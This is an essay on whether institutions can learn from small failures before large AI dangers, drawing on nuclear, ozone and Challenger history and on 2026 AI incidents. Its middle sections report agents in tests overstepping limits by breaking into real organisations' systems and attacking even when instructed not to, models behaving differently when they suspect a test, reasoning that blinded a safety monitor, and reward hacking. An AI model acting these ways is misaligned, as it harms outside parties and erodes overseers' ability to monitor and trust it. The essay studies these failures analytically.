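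There were many close calls. In October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order to take off, and pilots started down the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Scott Sagan, who reconstructed the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argues that safety devices can cause accidents and that military organisations had reasons to play down their mistakes.

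The long absence of nuclear war shows only that the yearly risk was not very high, so we can't tell from it whether the system had sound safeguards or needed a fair amount of luck.

The details of each incident can help show how close it came to war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Popular accounts that say he saved the world may overstate his role, because his superiors would probably have looked for radar confirmation before launching anything. The more such barriers remained, the less the outcome depended on him. The opposite mistake is also common. *Bound to Happen* (2019) argues that people overvalue their preferred explanations of history because they neglect other outcomes that could easily have happened. Someone who credits deterrence or the taboo with decades of peace should explain why those close calls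 would have ended safely anyway.

### When a substitute works

The ozone treaty had a better substitute for trials than nuclear weapons did, mainly because people could see whether it was working. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. They traced much of the gas to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen sharply. But a government that improves its nuclear safeguards may see no difference for decades. Feedback has to arrive while people can still act on it, so a delay matters less when a danger grows slowly than when it could strike at once.

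The small case also has to resemble the large one in whatever causes the harm. Scientists expected Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, to produce an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It produced one equal to 15 million, because a form of lithium they had assumed would do almost nothing added greatly to the blast. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had years of experience with smaller bombs but had not learned from them how this fuel would behave. A good test is to use the small cases to predict a somewhat larger one, which people could survive even if the prediction were wrong, before relying on them for the largest. If the prediction fails, the resemblance is weaker than people thought.

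Finally, someone needs both the authority and a motive to act on a warning. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets from earlier flights. This feedback came quickly and concerned the same kind of seal that later failed. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They had no power to stop the launch, and the managers who could were under pressure to keep to the schedule. Anyone who expects an institution to learn from small failures should therefore ask who can stop the work and what they would lose by stopping it.

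## Apply the checks to advanced AI

AI poses several dangers, and an institution that can handle one may be useless against another. Bank fraud using a cloned voice and an AI system that nobody can switch off may involve much the same technology, but banks deal with fraud every day and nobody has yet faced the second problem. The table covers four dangers, starting with the most familiar. "Agents" are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, for example by running commands on a computer.

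| Danger | Trials so far | Speed | Mismatch | Who survives a failure | Substitutes for trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and software flaws | Very many | Attackers and defenders adapt within months | Moderate: old laws apply, but old warning signs fail | Nearly everyone | Hardly needed |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Few, in clusters | New models every few months | Growing: tests suit earlier models | Everyone so far | Replays and simulations, which are getting harder to interpret |
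| Gradual loss of human influence | None complete | Probably years or decades | Severe: institutions have always needed people | Most people, perhaps without the power to reverse it | Loose historical comparisons |
| Irreversible loss of control | None | Possibly faster than any institution | Severe | Nobody able to correct it | Smaller incidents, if they resemble it |

These are judgments, and people disagree most about speed.

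### How much time will there be?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI systems able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. People would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, while parliaments and courts worked at much the same speed as before. Governments took 13 years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If a century of change took only ten years, 13 years' worth of change would take about 16 months.

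In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people would have time to adapt by trial and error. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the adoption of those products. For example, electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions, and they regard a sudden loss of control as speculative.

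The two predictions are partly about different things, since inventions can come quickly while organisations adopt them slowly. Whether the speed of invention or the speed of adoption matters depends on the danger. People can lose influence over the economy only as fast as companies and governments hand work to machines, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies directly to that danger. It is much less reassuring about harm that one system could do from inside a laboratory before any other organisation had adopted it.

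Adoption can also be quick where nobody has to rebuild anything or ask permission, as journals and conferences have found.

### What institutions did in 2026

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals have reviewed them. Writing a plausible paper used to take weeks, which kept the numbers down without any rule. As AI made writing easier, arXiv first tightened its policy in computer science. The Decoder reported that it began to rely on outside peer review there to filter review articles and position papers. By September 2026, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

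Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That is an increase of about 4 per cent. Doubling every two years requires growth of about 3 per cent a month, so the cap made no obvious difference, though a single month is weak evidence and the total might have been higher without it. A limit per person also can't do much if more people are submitting.

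STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and one author must explain each paper in a video. Recent meetings had drawn about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

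Both cases involve the same kind of mismatch as maize without lime. The effort of writing a paper had a hidden benefit, because it was fairly good evidence that the author understood the subject. The video is meant to replace that evidence. Mistakes do little harm in either place, but the server can revise its rules every month, while the conference meets once a year. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of changing in an important way each month, there is a 46 per cent chance that conditions will change before the conference can apply what it has learned.

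The US government acted faster by using powers it already had. An executive order in June created a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

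This gives some support to the idea that old institutions have general tools, since officials needed no new law to take a model off the market. They acted quickly, but people can learn from the episode only if they can find out what the government was looking for and whether it found it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not say.

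### Fraud and software flaws

Inherited institutions have their best chance against fraud. Suppose a bank wants to know whether calling customers back before large transfers cuts successful frauds from 2 per cent of attempts to 1 per cent. It needs about 2,300 attempts with the calls and 2,300 without them, the same numbers as for the grain stores, and a large bank can record that many quickly. Victims notice that their money has gone, fraud is already a crime, and other banks can copy whatever works.

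AI companies see many attempts at misuse too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including scams and hacking, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used each case to strengthen its safeguards and sometimes shared information with the authorities and other firms. It had published three earlier reports in 2025. The record is incomplete because a company can't report misuse it doesn't detect, but people can learn a great deal from dangers that recur this often.

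Old customs can still fail. People have long treated a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of who is calling, just as Tukanoans may have relied on sourness to judge whether their bread had stood long enough. Voice cloning makes that sign unreliable. Families can adopt a new one, such as a password, but some will lose money to scams before they do.

Software flaws are more worrying because attackers may find them faster than defenders can repair them. OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules, and it set out to guard against criminal use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A company can put such safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on one that anyone can download and alter.

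The delay before downloadable models match the best closed ones gives defenders a rough deadline. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent downloadable models matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to its list of publications. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Software companies can use the newest models to find flaws in their own products before others have anything as good. That helps phones that update overnight, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years will miss the deadline.

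Most failures of this kind leave plenty of survivors who can learn from them. The exception would be a flaw in software that nearly everybody uses, because thousands of organisations could fail on the same day and would all be learning from what is in effect one trial.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems, and encouraged other labs to check their records. Two days earlier, on 28 July, UK AISI's security team had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations. The worst behaviour came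 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, though no harm resulted. Meta and Google have also had incidents.

These episodes can serve as trials only if somebody notices them. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth case, a January break-in that nobody could learn from for about seven months. A first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

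There were also fewer independent trials than runs. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, but four of these runs used the same test, and one outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. All nine were runs of the same model, so they are far from nine independent pieces of evidence.

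The organisations responded quickly by historical standards. In 1974, United's warning had not reached TWA after six weeks, whereas Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of such tests. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August and has since described closer monitoring, better-isolated tests and stricter requirements for outside partners. AISI reported its own security changes on 1 October, and on 12 October it published its view of the practices AI developers most urgently need.

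Unlike accident investigators, researchers can also rerun the incident. They start a copy of the model at a chosen point in the record, change some of the information it receives, and see what it does. A single incident can therefore produce hundreds of trials without harming anyone.

These replays changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had said the break-ins were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue the task. The first explanation was the kind of mistaken story March and his co-authors had warned about, but the company corrected it within six weeks.

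Anthropic's replays also showed which warnings worked on its model Opus 4.7. Evidence that a target was a real, long-established company made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the target from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays in which AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even with 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, the model continued its attack every time, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would do harm. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays. The two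 experiments aren't strictly comparable, since an operator's instruction may influence a model more than a line in a summary does, but they are a reason to doubt that a warning that stops one model will stop the next.

### Why fewer attacks are hard to read as learning

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the full investigation, which AISI published on 23 October. Besides the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to complete such an attack in 60 per cent of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 tried in 1 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none.

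The company appears to have learned from its mistakes, but the later models were also much more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A model may behave well because it is safer or because it is better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently credit the first explanation.

Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, suspects one in a share *s* of runs, and attacks in a share *p* of the others. The testers then see attacks in a share

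(1 − *s*) × *p*

of all runs. If they see attacks in 1 per cent of runs and the model suspects a test half the time, its rate when it suspects nothing is 2 per cent. If it suspects a test 98 per cent of the time, that rate is 50 per cent. Running the test ten thousand more times would measure the 1 per cent very precisely without telling anyone which of these is true.

The testers would need to know *s*, and they can only estimate it. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned being tested while it worked, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised the exercise as a test of its conduct 45 per cent of the time. In April, UK AISI had found in another study that every model it examined could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when prompted.

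Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake, but doesn't realise that its conduct is being tested, may attack because it expects to hurt nobody. In Anthropic's simulations, every run with a severely harmful action included some sign that the model regarded the systems or the people as unreal. Since the surroundings were simulated, it is hard to say how much such an action should count against the model.

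Anthropic's figures for the newer models were much higher than AISI's. In its simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including creating a false identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 was the worst of Anthropic's models in both studies, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

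Even a real improvement may not come from learning from the incidents. Anthropic says it had not closely tracked this kind of biased reasoning before it investigated the incidents, and that the decline seems to come from other changes in training. The decline is still an improvement, like the faster wheels that volunteers made without understanding them, but people who don't know what caused it can't be sure of keeping it in the next model.

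Some of the improvement is probably real. Anthropic found that adding more training exercises on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, which is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models. Mythos 5.1 also never tried to escape in simulated programming tasks where Mythos 5 had tried in 59 per cent of runs. Nobody yet knows how much of this carries over to real work.

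OpenAI's models show the opposite trend. In AISI's exercises, GPT-5.5 never tried to complete an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 per cent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the increase in September. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so the increase may reflect the newer models' greater ability to overcome them. But Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes the increase as hard to interpret as the decrease at Anthropic. OpenAI's own tests found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

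Future incidents may be harder to learn from. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Can gradual release provide the trials?

AI companies have long argued that releasing systems step by step lets everyone learn while the stakes are low. OpenAI (2023) made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that society and AI should adapt to each other and that people get few chances to correct a powerful system introduced all at once. It also said it would change its plans for continued release if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. This is close to Wildavsky's position, including his exception for errors that nobody could recover from.

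The events of 2026 support the companies on one point, since laboratory tests alone missed important problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on an earlier case in which a model's most worrying behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it under supervision. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling.

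Gradual release provides trials only if people can see what goes wrong and withdraw a release. A company can withdraw a closed model, as happened in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The increase in capability from one release to the next also has to be small. A company that releases a much more capable model every few months may release each one before it has understood the last, particularly if its rivals are doing the same.

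Success can also be misleading. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A company that takes many uneventful months as evidence of reliability is in much the same position as a government that credits its security procedures for every year without an attack.

### When institutions no longer need people

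*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that does not depend on a break-in or an AI rebelling. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each organisation will have reasons to use fewer people, and those that refuse may lose to competitors that don't.

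Their section on culture applies Boyd and Richerson's theory directly. Ideas and customs compete for people's attention, and some spread by exploiting human weaknesses. But until now, every custom has needed people to carry it. This gave an advantage to customs that helped their followers flourish. It also limited the damage that harmful customs could do, since a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This protection was never complete, as the history of ideologies shows, but every society so far has had it.

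AI could remove that limit, because systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas can pass them to other systems without a person in between. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that AI systems can easily process and transmit. Their early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on the text. Other companies' models could then reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

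On the general-feature reading, old rules can help with new dangers as long as the features they rest on last. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI might change one of these features, employers' need for human labour. This is the strongest objection to relying on old institutions under the first of the six checks. Workers seem to have shared in US growth for over a century, with pay for work making up about 60 per cent of output. But employers needed human labour throughout that time, so the record doesn't show what would happen if they no longer needed it.

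Oil states and pensioners offer partial comparisons. Governments funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable to them. Norway, the usual exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil. Rich countries spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they no longer need, which suggests that votes, laws and affection can protect people who have no economic power. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, so none of these cases shows how well votes would protect a whole population that the state could do without.

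Kulveit and colleagues say that societies slowly develop "antibodies" to new harms, as they did with spam and some kinds of online propaganda. AI can produce and test new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise the old ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, though, people will have decades to notice that they are losing influence and to pass laws against it. That is the best reason for optimism about this danger, but it depends on people still having enough influence to pass those laws when they notice.

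*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show how choices that suit each person can still harm a culture. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person available. The typical learner falls short by *α*, but results vary by *β*, so occasionally somebody surpasses the original. Using AI as a helper reduces the shortfall a little and the variation very little, while letting AI do most of the work reduces both a great deal.

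If all of *N* people copy the same person, the average learner ends up about *α* − 0.58*β* below that person, while the best skill in the population grows in each generation by about

*β*(ln *N* + 0.58) − *α*

The table shows results for 1,000 people when *α* is 10 and *β* is 2. As in one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, a helper reduces *α* by 20 per cent and *β* by 5 per cent, and a replacement halves both.

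| Use of AI | Average learner's shortfall | Growth of the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| As a helper | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| As a replacement | 4.4 | 2.5 |

In the simulations of Zhong and colleagues, anyone who switches to letting AI do the work gets better results at once, but if everyone switches, progress is half as fast as with no AI. Letting AI do the work therefore takes over whenever people copy whoever is doing better. Groups that use AI as a helper can win in the long run, but only if group boundaries are strong.

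Hanson thinks the modern world has lost such boundaries, and people everywhere use the same few AI models. The calculation leaves out discoveries that AI systems make themselves, which might more than make up for slower human progress. People would then be richer, but they would not have regained any influence over their culture's direction.

This danger is also hard to learn from because it may never produce a clear failure. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people live comfortably and human art flourishes while machines make more and more of the important decisions. An institution that changes its rules only after a disaster would have nothing to respond to. By the time people were plainly worse off, they might have lost the wealth, votes and bargaining power they would need to reverse the process.

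### Irreversible loss of control

Bostrom's argument that we can't learn from this kind of disaster by suffering it applies fully here. Nobody has experience of an AI system that people permanently cannot stop or correct, and the nearest substitutes for that experience are the smaller incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions.

In 2026, AI developers could see whether small cases had prepared them for somewhat larger ones. Before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic had published examples of models that explained away evidence or acted recklessly in milder ways. The company therefore regards the incidents as more serious versions of a known problem. It had the right general idea of what could go wrong but did not predict how serious the problem would be, a mistake similar to the one made by the designers of Castle Bravo.

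The small incidents may also differ from the large danger in the ways that matter most. In Anthropic's four cases, each model worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it was doing. A system that escaped human control for good would probably have to hide its intentions, at least for a while. Just as going upstairs helps only in small floods, practice at catching careless agents may be of limited use against deceptive ones.

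There are signs of this problem even without deliberate deception. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic has since built other monitors that catch such behaviour reliably. It learned something useful from a small failure, but the model in this case was not trying to defeat the monitor.

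People who think a sudden loss of control is very unlikely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can accept all this and still prefer ordinary adjustment, since precautions can also do harm. But they need to give reasons why such a loss is improbable, such as the obstacles a system would meet in the real world. Courts, markets and regulators have never dealt with anything like it, so the case can't rest on their past success.

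More time would help with testing, which is one reason Anthropic gives for supporting a coordinated slowdown. Developers could use the time to make predictions that can be proved wrong. Before releasing a model, a company could publish its estimate of how often the model will exceed its instructions in monitored use, and let outsiders compare the estimate with what happens. If the estimates were repeatedly too low, the company would learn that it has good reason to distrust its judgment about the larger danger while people could still switch the model off.

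## Put deliberate plans to the same test

A coordinated slowdown would give developers time for such predictions, but it would also be a deliberate plan for managing AI, and nobody has ever carried one out. People who distrust old institutions because those institutions have never faced this danger should also ask whether the proposed replacement has faced it.

The case for replacing them often runs like this:

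1. A rule suits a danger only if people have tried it on dangers of that kind, or had a good substitute for trials.
2. Nobody has tried any rule on an AI system that people permanently cannot stop or correct, and the smaller incidents are doubtful substitutes.
3. So inherited institutions probably do not suit this danger.
4. So a designed plan would handle it better.

The argument supports its conclusion about inherited institutions, but its last step fails because a new plan is as untested against this danger as the common law is. Planners still need to show that they have better substitutes for trials than courts, markets and legislatures do. Bostrom gives good reasons why somebody has to act before an existential catastrophe, but no reason to expect any particular plan to be good.

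A deliberate plan may also bring back old dangers, which existing institutions are better prepared to handle. Suppose governments put all advanced AI under one authority. They would then have to stop that authority from abusing its power. People have tried to solve that problem thousands of times and have some well-tested rules for it, such as independent courts and regular elections. A plan that adds a rule to these institutions puts less at risk than one that bypasses them.

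### What planners have instead of trials

Unlike blind selection, planners can respond to a danger before it causes harm. Physicists at Los Alamos, for example, correctly calculated that the first atomic test would not set fire to the atmosphere. But theory can also fail in a new case, as it did when the same laboratory underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

AI planners have less theory to work with than those physicists had, so they depend more on analogy and simulation. They might borrow the idea of verifiable limits from nuclear treaties, for example, but a company can copy an AI model without anyone outside noticing, which makes limits on models harder to verify than limits on missile silos. Simulations are a weaker guide now that models often identify them as possible tests and may behave differently.

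A single plan also leaves nothing to compare it with. If every company follows the same limit for five years and no disaster happens, nobody will know whether the limit prevented one or a looser limit would have worked as well. People could learn more if companies followed different limits, but one careless company might then endanger everyone.

### Was Hayek consistent?

Hayek warned against redesigning society, yet he designed several institutions himself. He accepted that legislation could correct judge-made law, and in 1979 he proposed a new kind of legislature. Each citizen would vote for it once, at age 45, choosing members from their own age group to serve for 15 years. He also wanted governments to give up their monopoly on money and let private firms issue competing currencies.

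Scholars disagree about whether these proposals fit Hayek's evolutionism. In *Knowledge and Meliorism in the Evolutionary Theory of F. A. Hayek*, Sabooglu and Langlois (1995) think they don't. On their reading, Hayek objects to redesign mainly because people follow rules they can't fully put into words. Their ability to reason is itself a product of those rules, so they can never step outside the rules to choose better ones. Someone who believes this has little basis for designing a legislature.

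De Vlieghere, one of the critics who called Hayek Panglossian, thought reformers could manage with less knowledge. An engineer can improve a machine without being able to rebuild the whole industry that produced it, and people can likewise improve one institution while relying on others they don't understand. Sabooglu and Langlois reply that this analogy describes making a new product with existing equipment, whereas Hayek worried about people who want to replace the equipment.

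Their distinction is useful for judging AI plans. A law that makes companies report incidents is like a new product made with existing equipment, since existing courts can enforce it and the legislature can repeal it. Creating a world authority over AI would be more like replacing much of the equipment.

The economist Viktor Vanberg tried to reconcile Hayek's ideas about spontaneous evolution and deliberate design. He took Hayek to mean that competition works well only within a suitable framework of rules, which people may design. Sabooglu and Langlois object that Hayek thought the framework had evolved too, and conclude that the tension remains unresolved. More recently, Servant argued from Hayek's texts in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design* (2018) that spontaneous growth and constitutional design complement each other.

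Vanberg's idea is the most helpful one for new dangers, whether or not he is right about Hayek. Hayek's proposed legislature would have given a country one untested design, while his currency reform would have let people compare several currencies and abandon the bad ones. The reform could therefore succeed even if Hayek didn't know which currency would be best.

### Popper's piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper, a friend of Hayek's, trusted deliberate reform more than Hayek did, provided it went in small steps. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he criticised "utopian" engineers, who try to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, and preferred "piecemeal" engineers, who tackle one urgent evil at a time. A piecemeal engineer might change unemployment insurance, compare the results with what she expected, and look for side effects. Someone who changes everything at once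 can't tell which change caused which result. Sabooglu and Langlois note that Hayek resisted even piecemeal engineering, despite his own more radical proposals.

Popper's method lets planners run their own trials, but it works only if small mistakes do little damage. A small change in the rules for AI could permit something very dangerous, and if a limit on training is too loose, governments may not get the chance to tighten it. If the limit is too strict, companies lose money and patients may wait longer for new drugs, but governments can relax it the following year.

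This is a reason to start with strict limits and loosen them gradually. But strict limits also do harm, as Wildavsky's example of the polio vaccine shows. And the success of a strict limit is little evidence that a looser one would be safe.

### Hanson's doubts about reason

Hanson thinks modern cultures are drifting because selection among them has weakened, and he doubts that reasoning can replace that selection. Readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, quote him as arguing that innovation is faster when units have fewer members, and that competition between units therefore matters more than improvement inside them. He cites data on species and company cultures. If he is right, arguing about values inside one very large culture is a poor substitute for competition among many small ones.

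One reader replied that reason had done rather well, since several writers, some in the nineteenth century, had warned that contraception or equality for women would reduce births, but most people ignored them. The answer on the blog was that a few correct predictions don't make reason reliable. To judge its reliability, we would have to count the failed predictions too, which nobody in the discussion did. Another reader saw no fixed limit to reason and blamed the speed of change, which gives people too little time to adapt. On that view, slowing AI down would also make people better at planning for it.

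A third reader asked whether Hanson's argument undermines itself, since he has to reason about what helps a culture survive. The answer was that we can judge how well selection is working, for example from the number of cultures and the speed of change, without knowing which values are best. This is a good answer, and it suggests a more modest job for planners. They may be able to tell whether a set of rules will expose mistakes even when they can't tell which rule is right.

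### A limit corrected before anyone adopted it

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a rule that nobody had yet tried. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, its perplexity is

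(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Developers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Lower is better for both. Developers measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

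Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made this part of a wider plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The plan did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

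Pachocki had already named several problems, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the same two problems but still thought the measure was useful.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that companies could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

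Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

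| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but large-scale reinforcement learning made the later ones much more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was better.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies would lose little business by cheating, because customers don't care about a model's pretraining loss. The third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what people want.

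Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) overstates his view in summarizing it as a claim that the limit would not work.

All this took twelve days, and nobody had to get hurt first. American judges took more than 60 years to get from the case of the mislabelled poison to the case of MacPherson's Buick, and each step required an injured person to sue. Argument can correct some mistakes in a rule much faster than trial and error can, and with less harm.

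But Kaplan's best point came partly from evidence, because he could apply the proposed limit to existing models and see which ones it would have stopped. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* does something similar with downloadable models. It estimates that capability rose 52 per cent as fast among models with the same perplexity as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies under a limit, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because the models in his data came from companies that had no limit to work around.

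The dispute about reinforcement learning is harder to settle from past records. Anthropic audited four of its models that had gone through later training together. On a measure of misaligned behaviour where lower is better, the model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 and the one with the strongest scored 2.67. This suggests that stronger pretraining may make models safer. But as Kaplan admits, the model with the best score was also the most aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI has also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Nobody can know which effect would matter more under a limit until companies have trained models under one.

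The critics improved the proposed measure, but they could not work out where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Kaplan's combination of measures is also untried. He argues that companies would find it harder to cheat on a measure of finished models, because they would have to make their products worse or lie. That is plausible for products they sell but less so for models they use only in their own research, so his plan relies on outside evaluators who can test those models too.

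### Plans that allow for mistakes

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because companies could adopt it as a first standard and amend it over time. How well that would work depends on how easily people can find and correct mistakes. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions, and planners have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. If they can't correct mistakes, they have a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right. If they notice four out of five mistakes in time and can retry each of these once with the same odds, the chance rises to 75 per cent.

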